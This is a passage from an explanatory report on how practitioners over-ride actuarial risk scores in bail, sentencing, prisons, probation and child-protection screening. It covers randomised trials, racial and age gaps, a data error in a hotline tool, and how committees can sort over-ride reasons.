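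If the reviewers agree on 79 per cent of files, kappa is (0.79 − 0.58) ÷ 0.42 = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. If kappa is close to zero, the reviewers have no shared standard for judging the sergeant.

Blind review works best if the practitioner also decided from the file. The bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study usually made up their minds from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes, so a reviewer with the same report would have nearly all the information they had. The sergeant, however, went to see Callum. If she first recorded his injuries when she justified the over-ride, a reviewer who cannot see the justification will not know about them. The force could have reviewers rate each file without her reasons, then show them the reasons and let them change their ratings, to identify the cases where the visit mattered.

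Reviewers can also share the sergeant's mistakes. If every officer gives too much weight to a long criminal record, reviewers will approve when she does the same. To test accuracy rather than agreement, a force could use closed cases from a time when everyone received the same supervision, so that it knows how all of them turned out. It could give the same 50 files to all 30 officers and ask them to rank the people by risk. The officers would all have the same case mix, and their willingness to accept risk would not affect the ranking. Fifty files is still too few to rank the officers precisely, and officers may judge more boldly in an exercise than when they can be blamed for the result.

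### Withholding the score at random

A trial can show whether people make better decisions with a tool than without it. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the first randomised trial of a modern risk score in real bail hearings, in Dane County, Wisconsin. The tool was the Public Safety Assessment, which uses a person's age and criminal history. It comes with a recommendation either to demand cash bail or to accept a signature bond, a promise to return to court. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, staff calculated the score for every case but showed it to the judge only if the case number was even. A clerk gave out the numbers in sequence, so nobody could choose which group a case went into.

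Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 of the cases. Their counts can be used to calculate how often judges departed from the recommendation in each group.

| | Score withheld | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommended cash bail, judge accepted a signature bond | 57% (195 of 344) | 48% (162 of 335) |
| Tool recommended a signature bond, judge demanded cash bail | 15% (89 of 599) | 11% (70 of 613) |
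| All departures | 30% (284 of 943) | 24% (232 of 948) |

When the score was hidden, judges could not over-ride it, so the middle column shows how often judge and tool would disagree if the judge ignored the tool completely. Judges made the recommended decision 70 per cent of the time without seeing the score, and 76 per cent of the time when they could see it. A committee that saw only the second figure might conclude that judges relied on the tool. It might also mistake the downward over-ride rate of 48 per cent for defiance, though judges were even more lenient when the score was hidden.

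Random withholding also gets round the problem of selective outcomes. Imagine 1,000 hearings in each group. With the score, judges release 740 people without bail, of whom 145 offend and 595 do not. Without the score they release 760, of whom 160 offend and 600 do not. Nobody knows what the others would have done. But chance decided who went into which group, so both should contain about the same number of people who would offend if released. The judges with the score released 15 fewer of them, so they must have demanded bail from 15 more. In the same way, they must have demanded bail needlessly from 5 more people who would have behaved. They therefore made 15 fewer mistakes of one kind and 5 more of the other, or 10 fewer altogether. (This assumes that the score affects people only through the judge's decision, so judges must not tell defendants about it.)

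In the real data, showing judges the score did not reduce their mistakes. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in the trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. The score changed some decisions. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45 per cent got a signature bond when the judge saw the score and 58 per cent when the judge did not. But across all scores, 28 per cent of people whose judge saw the score and 27 per cent of those whose judge did not were involved in new criminal activity, and missed court dates and days in jail did not differ significantly. Danser and colleagues suspect that the tool did not predict well in the county and that bail had little effect on behaviour. They estimate that demanding bail would change the behaviour of only about 5 per cent of people.

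Recommendations sometimes have more influence than this. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30 to 40 per cent.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked how the tool would have done on its own. The tool alone did not set bail for any group in the trial, so they could calculate only upper and lower limits for its mistakes. For missed court dates and violent crime, the limits were enough to show that the tool would have made more mistakes than the judges. That seems to contradict the finding that 90 per cent of judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than their tool.

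Part of the explanation is probably that the Dane County tool was worse. Danser and colleagues found that people with high scores missed court only slightly more often than people with low ones. The two studies also differed in how they compared judges with tools, because Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, while Ben-Michael and colleagues took the tool's recommendations as they stood. The tool recommended cash bail for 36 per cent of people, while judges demanded it from about 25 per cent. Most people neither miss court nor commit a violent crime, so a harsher tool will recommend bail for many who would have done neither, and each of those recommendations counts as a mistake. The tool may have done worse than the judges partly because its designers were more cautious, just as Dunne is more cautious than Chen. In Dane County, a judge who often over-rode the tool was not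 showing poor judgement.

A police force could run a similar trial when it introduces a new tool, before officers get used to having the score. If the invented force hid the score in half of its 2,000 assessments for a year, and about 20 per cent of people reoffended, it would have a good chance of detecting a change in that rate of 5 percentage points or more, but would probably miss anything smaller. The trial would evaluate the tool and the officers as a group. The sergeant would have about 20 high-band cases with the score and 20 without, far too few to show whether seeing it helps her.

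## What do differences between demographic groups reveal?

One officer usually handles too few cases for her over-ride rate to show much about her judgement. An agency assesses hundreds or thousands of people from each large ethnic group, so a committee can often rule out chance as the cause of a gap between their over-ride rates, but explaining the gap is harder. If officers lower white people's bands more often than Black people's, the officers may be biased, the tool may have rated the white people too high, or more of the white people may have had circumstances the tool could not take into account, like Callum's broken legs.

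### Same band, both directions

Officers in the invented force moved 15 of the 700 people in the medium band to a lower band and 30 to a higher one. Suppose 280 of the 700 belong to ethnic group A and 420 to group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People in the medium band | 280 | 420 |
| Lowered | 14 (5.0%) | 1 (0.2%) |
| Raised | 4 (1.4%) | 26 (6.2%) |
| All over-rides | 18 (6.4%) | 27 (6.4%) |

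Most over-rides in group A reduced supervision, while nearly all of those in group B led to weekly visits and a curfew. A committee that saw only the bottom row would wrongly conclude that officers treat the two groups alike.

Combining the high and medium bands can create a false gap between groups. If officers lower people at the force's usual rates, 15 per cent from the high band and 2 per cent from the medium band, they will lower 17 of 200 people (8.5 per cent) in a group with 100 in each band, but only 7 of 220 (3.2 per cent) in a group with 20 in the high band and 200 in the medium band. Scores can also differ within a band. If most of group B's medium-band people score 58 and most of group A's score 31, officers have more reason to raise people in group B.

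Type of offence can also create a gap between groups. Orton, Hogan and Wormith's *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* covered 40,539 people in Ontario. Staff over-rode 15.4 per cent of the ratings, nearly always upward, so only about 370 over-rides were downward. Over-ride use varied by gender, race and offence. Orton's earlier master's thesis on a sample of the same size, *An Examination of the Professional Override in the Level of Service Inventory* (2014), reports more upward over-rides for people with sexual offences than for everyone else combined. This must mean a higher rate, because staff made about 5,900 upward over-rides and only about 1,300 people in the sample had committed sexual offences.

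Most people convicted of sexual offences are men, so staff who applied the same standards to both sexes would still raise men's ratings more often. But even if all 1,300 people convicted of these offences were men and staff had raised every one of their ratings, this would explain a gap between men and women of only 3 or 4 percentage points.

The Ontario over-rides generally made the ratings less accurate, but how much less depended on the offence. Among people with violent or sexual offences, the original ratings predicted most kinds of new offence significantly better than the final ratings did. The final ratings seemed slightly better at predicting new sexual offences, though that difference could be due to chance. Among people with non-violent offences, the two sets of ratings did about equally well. A committee that finds a gap between groups should therefore also check whether over-rides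 reduced accuracy more for one group than the other.

### Canada's federal prisons

The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Systemic Barriers* (2022), an audit of the federal prison service, made this kind of comparison when it examined how staff decide whether a new prisoner goes to minimum, medium or maximum security. A tool called the Custody Rating Scale recommends a level, and staff can over-ride it with a manager's approval. They did so in 30 per cent of assessments, and slightly under half of those over-rides were upward.

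| Over-ride | Indigenous prisoners | Non-Indigenous prisoners |
|---|---|---|
| Women raised from minimum | 53% | 27% |
| Men raised from minimum | 46% | 33% |
| Prisoners lowered from medium | 10% | 19% |

Among women whom the scale rated suitable for minimum security, the share whom staff sent to a higher level was 26 percentage points larger for Indigenous women than for other women. People who start in minimum security are more likely to get parole when they first become eligible, so the decision matters for years afterwards. The service admitted 3,880 Indigenous men and 462 Indigenous women during the audit period, so chance is unlikely to explain gaps of this size.

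The figures use the right denominators and separate upward from downward over-rides, but they do not compare people with the same score or offence. If the Indigenous prisoners in the minimum band tended to score closer to the cut-off than the other prisoners in that band, staff would have had more reason to move them to a higher one.

Canadian law makes the low rate of downward over-rides for Indigenous prisoners more surprising. Staff have to consider an Indigenous prisoner's "social history", which includes the effects of dispossession and of trauma passed down through families. Since 2019 they have not been allowed to use it to justify a higher security level. Staff so have an extra reason to lower Indigenous prisoners' security levels, yet they did this about half as often as for other prisoners.

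The auditors then read 20 files in which staff had raised an Indigenous prisoner's level. In their notes, staff justified each over-ride by security risk and did not discuss whether a culturally appropriate option, such as a healing lodge, could reduce that risk. This is good evidence that staff did not follow the policy on paper. But it does not show that they treated Indigenous prisoners differently, because the auditors chose the 20 files deliberately and did not report a matching set for other prisoners.

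Most over-rides for Black prisoners were downward, but 15 per cent of Black men still began their sentences in maximum security, compared with 6 per cent of white men. The scale may also put more Black men in medium and maximum security, in which case most of their over-rides could be downward even if staff were not especially lenient.

The scale itself may be part of the problem. Its developers used a sample of men more than 30 years ago, the prison service last validated it in 2012, and nobody had ever validated it for Black prisoners. It gives considerable weight to age, and Indigenous and Black prisoners are younger on average. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada recommended that the prison service review the scale with outside experts and regularly monitor how often staff over-ride it and why, and the service agreed.

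According to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts' *Systemic Barriers* (2023), each region was then to report the number of over-rides for Indigenous prisoners and the reasons for them, and national headquarters would analyse the reports. The service was also testing the scale on Black men and retesting it on women and Indigenous prisoners, with publication due by December 2023. The University of Regina was developing a separate process for Indigenous people and women. The committee asked for an analysis of the over-ride reasons by the end of 2023. The head of the service, Anne Kelly, told the committee that staff were good at collecting a prisoner's social history but still needed to get better at using it in decisions.

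The new reports may not be enough to show whether the gap is closing. They cover Indigenous prisoners, so headquarters would need the same figures for everyone else for comparison. The service now also requires senior managers to oversee over-rides for Indigenous prisoners. If that includes downward over-rides, staff may find it harder to lower an Indigenous prisoner's level than anyone else's, which could widen the gap.

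### The same score before different judges

A gap between two groups can arise even if no practitioner treats them differently, because different practitioners may handle their cases. Suppose two teams handle the invented force's 300 high-band cases. Whatever a person's ethnicity, the city team lowers the band in 25 per cent of its cases and the county team in 10 per cent.

| | Group A | Group B |
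|---|---|---|
| City team | 20 of 80 (25%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| County team | 4 of 40 (10%) | 16 of 160 (10%) |
| Whole force | 24 of 120 (20%) | 21 of 180 (12%) |

Across the force, officers lower people in group A far more often, though each team treats the groups identically. (The gap of 8 points is also only just outside the range that chance would produce 95 per cent of the time.)

Something similar happened in Kentucky, where a law from June 2011 recommended that judges not demand money bail from defendants with low or moderate risk scores. Judges could over-ride this recommendation upward by demanding bail and giving a reason. In the March 2024 version of the study of bail recommendations, Albright compared Black and white defendants in about 142,000 cases from before and after the change. Before it, judges were about equally lenient towards Black and white defendants with these scores.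 Afterwards, white defendants were 10 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail.

Differences in scores explain only part of this. If every judge had followed the recommendations, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail, because their scores were higher on average. The actual gap across all risk levels was 9.3 points. After adjusting for the exact score, the charge and other facts, Albright found that the recommendation increased the rate of lenient decisions by 17.5 points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants.

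But when Albright allowed for differences in how strongly judges responded to the recommendation, the difference between the two effects shrank by 75 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. Black people make up less than 5 per cent of defendants in over half of Kentucky's counties and more than 30 per cent in a handful of others. Judges who saw more Black defendants followed the recommendation less, with a response about 4 points weaker where the share of Black defendants was 10 points higher.

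This does not rule out race as a cause. Judges in racially mixed counties may respond less to the recommendation because they have more experience or face tougher elections, but Albright also suggests they may expect it to give them less political protection there. Whatever the cause, Black defendants more often had to pay for their release.

An earlier analysis is more consistent with unequal treatment by individual judges. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) examined 383,080 bail decisions about men, separating low scores from moderate ones. Differences between judges explained most of the gap between Black and white men at low scores. At moderate scores, a gap remained even when the men came before the same judge in the same month. The April 2025 version of the paper does not include the analysis of race, so a committee should treat these findings as provisional.

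The right remedy depends on where the gap comes from. If it comes from differences between teams, as in the invented force, the agency needs to agree a common standard for over-rides. Training individual officers to avoid bias would do little. If the gap exists within teams, the agency has to look at how the same officers treat different people.

### Leniency towards the young

In Virginia, judges departed from a tool partly because they had a different aim. Since the early 2000s, courts there have used a risk score when sentencing people for non-violent felonies. The tool recommends keeping people with low scores out of jail and prison. Young people get high scores because age is one of the best predictors of reoffending, but courts have traditionally considered them less to blame and so punished them less.

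To separate the tool's effect from that of the judges, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compares sentences before and after the tool was introduced, for people who were eligible for the assessment and people who were not. It then simulates what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations.

| Change for defendants under 23, relative to older ones | What happened | If judges had always complied |
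|---|---|---|
| Chance of jail or prison | up 4 points | up 15 points |
| Length of sentence | up 12% | up 53% |

Judges thus spared young people most of the harsher treatment that the tool would have brought. This probably limited how much the tool could reduce crime, because young people are among those most likely to reoffend and judges were reluctant to lock them up. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that introducing the tool reduced reoffending. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict compliance with the tool would have reduced imprisonment overall but increased sentences for young people.

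If a committee finds that officers lower the risk scores of many people under 23, it should ask why. An officer who says "He is 19 and should get another chance" is judging how to treat someone, while one who says "He is 19, so he is unlikely to reoffend" is making a prediction, and probably a bad one. An agency that wants officers to be lenient to young people should give them a separate reason code for it, or write a policy over-ride so that all young people get the same treatment.

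Leniency towards the young can also affect the figures for ethnic groups. If Black people in an agency's caseload are younger on average, as they are in Canada's federal prisons, officers who lower young people's risk ratings more often will also lower a larger share of Black people's ratings, whatever their views on race. The committee can check for this by comparing over-ride rates between ethnic groups among people of similar age.

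Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool changed racial disparities across Virginia, although they could not rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences. Disparities did grow in the courts where the tool had the most influence, which a committee looking only at the statewide result would have missed. Black defendants had higher scores, and judges were also more likely to be lenient to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores.

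### When over-rides narrow a gap

In child protection, over-rides seem to have reduced a racial gap. Call screeners in Pennsylvania use a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect the agency should investigate. Cheng and colleagues studied their decisions in 2022. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the tool would have sent a larger share of reports about Black children than about white children for investigation, and the screeners narrowed the gap. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the screeners, who looked at each family's whole situation and adjusted for the tool's limitations.

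That may well be right, but a smaller gap does not prove it, because careless over-riding tends to narrow whatever gap the tool produces. Suppose a tool would send 60 of 100 Black families and 40 of 100 white families for investigation, and screeners follow it half the time and toss a coin otherwise. They will investigate about 55 Black families and 45 white ones, so the gap will fall from 20 points to 10 even though they know nothing about the families.

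Equal rates are also not the purpose of screening. Closing the gap would harm Black children if screeners did it by dismissing reports about those who were in danger, and it would help nobody if they did it by investigating more white families who had done nothing wrong. The agency needs to know what happened to the children whose reports screeners closed against the tool's advice. If few of them came to harm, and the rate was similar for Black and white children, the screeners probably did correct the tool. *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024), a review of the research, cites another study in which caseworkers' over-rides improved accuracy, which makes this explanation more plausible.

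Most bail studies suggest the opposite. Riley's review concludes that judges' over-rides more often favour white defendants and count against Black and Latino ones. Call screeners and bail judges have different information and fear different mistakes, so a committee should not assume that its own practitioners behave like either.

### Bias, correction or missing facts

Suppose officers in a force lower 20 per cent of group A's high-band cases and 10 per cent of group B's, and the gap remains when we compare people of similar age, score and offence handled by the same team. The gap has three likely explanations, and each predicts something different.

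| Explanation | What the committee would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Officers are biased | They lower a file more often when the name on it suggests group A |
| Officers are correcting the tool | At the same score, people in group A reoffend less than people in group B |
| The groups differ in facts the tool lacks | The gap disappears among people for whom those facts are the same |

More than one explanation may be true. For example, the tool might slightly overrate group A's risk, while officers overcorrect because they like people from that group.

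To test for bias, the force could give its 30 officers 40 invented files each. Every file would have two versions, identical except for the name and photograph, and each officer would see only one version of each file. That would produce 600 decisions on each version, enough for a good chance of detecting a gap of about 6 percentage points. Officers may guess the purpose and behave better than usual, so finding no bias would be less convincing than finding bias.

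An analyst can test whether the tool treats the groups differently by comparing outcomes for people who had the same original score. If 40 per cent of the people in group B's high band reoffend and only 25 per cent of those in group A's do, the tool overrates group A relative to group B, and officers have good reason to lower more of group A's ratings. The analyst has to include everyone the tool originally put in the band, because if officers have already moved the safest people in group A down, those who remain will look more dangerous than the full set the tool rated high.

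Arrest records can distort this test. If police patrol group B's neighbourhoods more heavily, people in group B will have more new arrests for the same behaviour. The tool will seem accurate, or even too lenient towards group B, when it is too harsh. The same problem affects the scores because, as Stevenson and Doleac point out, past convictions partly reflect how police and prosecutors treated people. Offences that victims nearly always report are a better measure, but there are fewer of them.

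To check whether missing facts explain the gap, the committee would compare people in the two groups who have the same circumstances, such as a serious injury. If officers lower the scores of 40 per cent of injured people in each group and 8 per cent of the rest, a difference in how many people are injured could explain the gap. But officers can only act on injuries they know about, and the sergeant learned about Callum's broken legs because she visited him. If officers visit more people in group A before deciding, they will find more broken legs in that group, and the gap will seem justified even though the officers gave group A a better chance of a lower score. The committee should therefore also compare how often officers visited each group.

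### What outcomes can show

Comparing reoffending rates among people whose scores officers lowered may not reliably show whether officers applied the same standard to each group. If 25 per cent of those from group A reoffend and 10 per cent of those from group B, officers might seem to have required stronger evidence before lowering the score of someone from group B.

That comparison can mislead because it uses averages. Suppose officers lower the score of anyone whose risk of reoffending they estimate at under 20 per cent, and their estimates are always accurate. If most people below that line have a risk of 18 per cent in group A and 5 per cent in group B, the people whose scores were lowered in group A will reoffend more often, even though the officers applied the same standard to both groups.

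The borderline cases, where a lenient officer would lower the score but a strict one would not, are more informative. Suppose two such officers have similar caseloads, each with 100 people from group A. The strict officer lowers 10 scores, and 1 of those people reoffends. The lenient officer lowers 20, and 4 reoffend. The lenient officer's 10 extra people include 3 extra reoffenders, so about 30 per cent of the borderline people in group A reoffend. If the same calculation gives 10 per cent for group B, officers are holding group B to a stricter standard. A real force would need many more cases, and officers whose caseloads really are similar.

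More analysis is possible in courts that assign judges by rota. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, used the near-random assignment of judges in New York City to estimate how many Black and white defendants would misbehave if judges released everyone. An analyst can use that estimate to compare people who would have behaved equally well, as in this made-up example.

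| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Would offend if released (estimated) | 20 | 30 |
| Released | 80 | 65 |
| Released and offended | 12 | 13 |
| Released, among those who would not offend | 68 of 80 (85%) | 52 of 70 (74%) |

Group B is riskier on average, which explains some of the 15-point gap in release rates. But judges also released fewer of the people in group B who would have caused no trouble. Arnold and colleagues attribute two-thirds of the gap between Black and white defendants in New York to unequal release rates among people with the same potential for misconduct. Their measure includes unequal treatment from any source, whether judges are prejudiced or rely on something correlated with race, such as an address.

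A police force cannot easily copy this method. It also has to consider decisions officers make before there is a score to over-ride. Riley interviewed 74 people who work in or around American pretrial services, many of them in Virginia, where officers interview defendants and fill in the tool. The rules there count someone as employed if they work at least 20 hours a week or are the main carer for a child or relative. One officer did not care whether a person paid tax on the work, as long as it gave structure to their time. Another officer might refuse to count undeclared work, which would give the person a higher score.

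If more people in group B do casual work, the second officer's reading of the rule will raise that group's scores without any over-rides. The committee could find identical over-ride rates for both groups in every band and still miss the unequal treatment. To detect it, the committee would need to have two officers score the same interviews separately and check whether they disagree more often about one group than the other.

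## When do over-rides in one type of case point to a fault in the tool?

If most officers who deal with car thieves lower the thieves' risk bands, the tool may be rating car thieves too high. If only one constable keeps lowering them, he probably has an unusual view of car theft. Banking regulators similarly treat frequent over-rides as a possible sign of a defective model.

The committee has to know who handled the cases before it draws either conclusion. Suppose the invented force has 40 car thieves in the high band and officers lower the ratings of 15 (38 per cent), compared with 15 per cent of the whole band. Suppose also that one constable made 12 of those 15 over-rides.

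| | Constable lowered | Colleagues lowered | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| If he handled 14 of the 40 | 12 of 14 (86%) | 3 of 26 (12%) | the constable |
| If he handled 32 of the 40 | 12 of 32 (38%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | the type of case |

A constable who handled 32 of the 40 would be a specialist who treats car thieves much as his colleagues do. (Eight cases are too few to be sure of that, so the committee would want another year's figures.)

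If the over-rides stem from the type of case, the tool may lack a fact that officers know, and their written reasons should then keep mentioning it. Or the tool may be badly calibrated for car thieves, meaning that the share who reoffend differs from the share it predicts. If its estimates for the 40 average 55 per cent and only 12 of them (30 per cent) reoffend, something is wrong with the formula. The data may also be wrong. For example, a software update might make the database record every car theft twice, doubling each thief's harm score. Someone could find the error in an afternoon by recalculating a few scores from the court records.

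Over-rides may also cluster in one type of case when the tool has no fault. Staff may not be using the scores at all. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores but paid attention to extreme ones. Or the tool may be right about car thieves and the officers may all be making the same mistake.

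### A hotline with wrong scores

Wrong data are the easiest of these faults to study, because a researcher can correct the data and see what the score should have been. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania made this possible by being open about an error in its own tool.

The county introduced the tool in August 2016 to help screeners at its child protection hotline decide which reports of neglect to investigate. One statistical model estimates the risk that the county will later remove a child from home, and another the risk of a further call about the child. The software converts each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and shows the screener the highest score for any child in the call. If a child scores 18 or more for removal, the software flags the call for investigation. Closing a flagged call is a downward over-ride and requires a supervisor's approval.

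For some calls, the database wrongly returned zeros when the software looked up facts about the family, so a family with a long history of contact with child welfare could be scored as if it had none. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) report in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* that the error lasted until February 2019 and that the screeners did not know about it. Displayed scores were about one point too low on average.

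In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the displayed scores with the scores the tool would have produced from the right data. They excluded calls that the law requires the county to investigate and calls about families already under investigation, leaving 11,802. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right. When a score was wrong, screeners often departed from it.

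| What the screener saw | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| A flag | 66% |
| A flag that appeared only because of the error | 57% |
| A score of 11 to 15 that was too low | almost 60% |
| A score of 11 to 15 that was correct or too high | about 30% |

Screeners over-rode 34 per cent of all flags and 43 per cent of the wrong ones. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among families who should have been flagged, screeners investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. But outside the flagged calls, they did not clearly treat scores that were too high differently from correct ones.

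The county's offers of services after the investigations suggest that the screeners were right to override the low scores. Among the investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county offered services to more than half of those whose scores were too low and to 15 per cent of the others. This is decent evidence but not proof, because county staff decided who got services and could see the same family history as the screeners. Nobody independently measured which children came to harm.

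De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that screeners could still open the full records and that many had learned the job before there was a score. That experience may not have mattered much, since Cheng and Chouldechova found no evidence that senior screeners compensated for the error better than newer ones.

Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) later repeated their analysis in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, adjusting for the month, the screener and the type of allegation. They warn that the error did not affect families at random. Among families with the same correct score, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was accurate. If screeners had only recognised the error and corrected for it, the odds would have been equal. The affected families must have differed in some other way, perhaps in what the caller reported,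 so part of the gap between 60 and 30 per cent may have nothing to do with the error.

The later analysis also found less favorable results for flags, with a wrong flag roughly doubling the odds of an investigation. The estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could be anything from none to a fourfold increase. Some screeners probably investigated families they would otherwise have left alone.

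Practitioners elsewhere have corrected mistakes in the opposite direction. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of Maryland judges who received miscalculated sentencing recommendations. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh, but followed ones that were too lenient for violent offences. A fault that makes scores too high may therefore produce many downward over-rides in one agency and few in another.

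### Finding the fault from the over-rides

A committee in Allegheny would have seen only the displayed scores, but it could have noticed that screeners were investigating around 30 per cent of the calls with the lowest scores. Most wrong scores were too low, so a committee that monitored only downward over-rides would have missed these upward over-rides, which were the main sign of the fault.

To find the cause, somebody would have had to compare the family files for perhaps 20 of those low-scoring calls with the values the tool had used. The screeners couldn't do this because the software showed them only the score. A force should therefore store the input values with every score, alongside the fields in Callum's record. If his file lists three burglaries and the stored input is zero, the mismatch shows the fault without further statistics.

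Practice at the hotline also differed between workers. The 11 senior screeners investigated more calls at every displayed score than the 16 junior and 49 temporary ones, though their calls had almost the same average score (13.3 against 13.0). Supervisors told Cheng and Chouldechova that they sometimes gave complex cases to experienced screeners. But the difference remained after adjusting for the allegations and other recorded facts, and correcting the database would not have removed it.

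The error could also have led a committee to suspect racial bias. At almost every displayed score, screeners investigated calls about Black children more often than calls about white children. But calls about white children were more likely to have scores that were too high. If a Black family and a white family both have a displayed score of 15, but the white family's correct score is 12, a screener who reads both files carefully has more reason to investigate the Black family. Cheng and Chouldechova attribute the gap to the error and to other differences between the cases.

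De-Arteaga and colleagues also found little sign that screeners treated groups differently when they departed from the tool. After the tool was introduced, the rate of investigation fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. Among families whose correct score called for a flag, the rate rose for both groups, a little more for white children, and did not vary with neighbourhood poverty. Fogliato and colleagues found that screeners narrowed both the racial and economic gaps the tool would have produced.

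### When everyone makes the same mistake

Many workers in Allegheny departed from the tool in the same kind of case, and the tool was wrong. Many probation staff have also departed from their tool with people convicted of sexual offences, but that tool was mostly right in those cases.

*Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism* (Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo, 2012) covers 1,905 Canadians convicted of sexual offences and 24,245 convicted of other crimes. Staff over-rode the tool for 35.1 per cent of those convicted of sexual offences and 15.1 per cent of the others. Across both groups, they raised 14.9 per cent of ratings and lowered 1.6 per cent.

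Raising the ratings made predictions less accurate, especially for people convicted of sexual offences. If the tool had underrated this group, raising their ratings should have improved the predictions. The tool already ranked them about as well as it ranked everyone else, with an AUC of 0.77 for any new offence and 0.74 for a new sexual offence. Wormith and colleagues concluded that staff had raised the ratings too much and had relied partly on characteristics unrelated to risk.

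The same happened with young people. Schmidt, Sinclair and Thomasdóttir (2016), in *Predictive validity of the youth level of service/case management inventory*, compared 204 young people who had committed sexual offences with 185 who had committed other offences. Probation officers over-rode the tool for 74.0 per cent of the first group and 41.6 per cent of the second, always upward. The over-rides made the predictions less accurate in both groups.

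*Clinical Override Use With the Youth Level of Service/Case Management Inventory* (Schmidt, Killen and colleagues, 2024), a larger study of 1,259 young people, found a much lower over-ride rate of 10.8 per cent. Officers were again more likely to over-ride if the offence was sexual or violent, and accuracy fell to the level of chance among the young people whose ratings they changed. *Validation and examination of the Ohio Youth Assessment System*, which used data from a county court in the American Midwest, found that the tool predicted general reoffending better for young people who had committed sexual offences than for others, and that over-rides again reduced its accuracy.

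Some of these over-rides may have been precautions, like those under the US federal policy on sexual offences. Of the Canadians convicted of sexual offences, 3.7 per cent committed another one. A probation officer might accept that figure and still want to supervise all of them closely because another offence would do so much harm. The federal policy helps explain why sexual offences account for 3.1 per cent of Cohen and colleagues' sample but 26.3 per cent of the people whose ratings officers changed.

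Agreement between officers is weaker evidence than it looks, because officers who took the same training course, work for the same managers and read the same news do not form their views independently. The research on sexual offences is about raising ratings, but officers could share a lenient mistake just as easily. For example, a whole force might believe that men with good jobs rarely hurt their partners, and lower the ratings of all such men.

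This is also a problem for anyone who wants to use practitioners' agreement to improve a tool. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) proposes a method and tries it on data from child protection hotlines. Practitioners' agreement could help a tool learn what it had missed when its scores were wrong, as in Allegheny, but a tool that learned from probation officers' over-rides in sexual offence cases would probably have become less accurate.

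### Sorting the reasons

The officers' reason codes help a committee decide which explanation to test first. Suppose it sorts the invented force's 60 downward over-rides.

| Kind of reason | Example | Over-rides | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact the tool lacks | he has broken both legs | 22 | test the fact against outcomes before adding it to the tool |
| A fact the tool already scores | he has been quiet for months | 9 | check the weight the tool gives it, then retrain officers or correct the tool |
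| An aim other than risk | a curfew would cost him his job | 8 | leave the band alone and record the change in supervision separately |
| A wrong record | the third burglary was his brother's | 3 | correct the record, recalculate the score and look for similar errors |
| "Other" or blank | | 18 | read the files and improve the list of codes |

When officers justify an over-ride with a fact that the tool already scores, they are usually counting it twice, as US federal officers often did. But they may have noticed that the tool gives the fact too little weight. For example, if officers cite months without incident, an analyst can compare people with the same score. If those who have gone months without incident reoffend as often as the rest, the tool already gives that fact enough weight, and the committee should tell officers so. If they reoffend less often, the developers should correct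 the formula.

The committee should keep aims other than estimating risk out of the tool. Moving someone to the medium band so that he can keep his job would hide his risk from the next officer who opens the file and from anyone who later tests the tool. "Has a job" is too vague as a code for the over-ride's reason, because the officer could mean either that employed people reoffend less, which an analyst can test, or that he or she does not want the person to lose the job.

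Hospitals have much more experience of sorting over-rides by reason, because doctors are prompted to give one when they ignore a software alert. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* covers an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors over-rode it 742 times, and in 283 of those cases (38 per cent) they chose "will repeat the blood pressure measurement". Many of them presumably doubted the reading that had set off the alert. If police officers gave doubts about the criminal record as their reason for 38 per cent of a force's over-rides, the committee should have the database checked before it looks at any officer.

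An alert can also be badly designed even when all its data are correct. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a suicide alert that responded to diagnoses such as depression in a patient's general problem list rather than to the reason for the current admission. A police tool that treated a 20-year-old caution like a current charge would have a similar fault.

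Sorting works only if staff give real reasons. The two Saudi hospitals covered by *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* recorded millions of over-rides but could learn very little from most of them. Staff gave no reason for 37.7 per cent of the alerts they over-rode. For another 43.3 per cent they chose "physician approved override", which identifies who agreed but not why. They typed their own explanation in fewer than 1 case in 200, and about two-thirds of those entries were nonsense such as "Gjgfh".

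### Testing a reason before adding it to the tool

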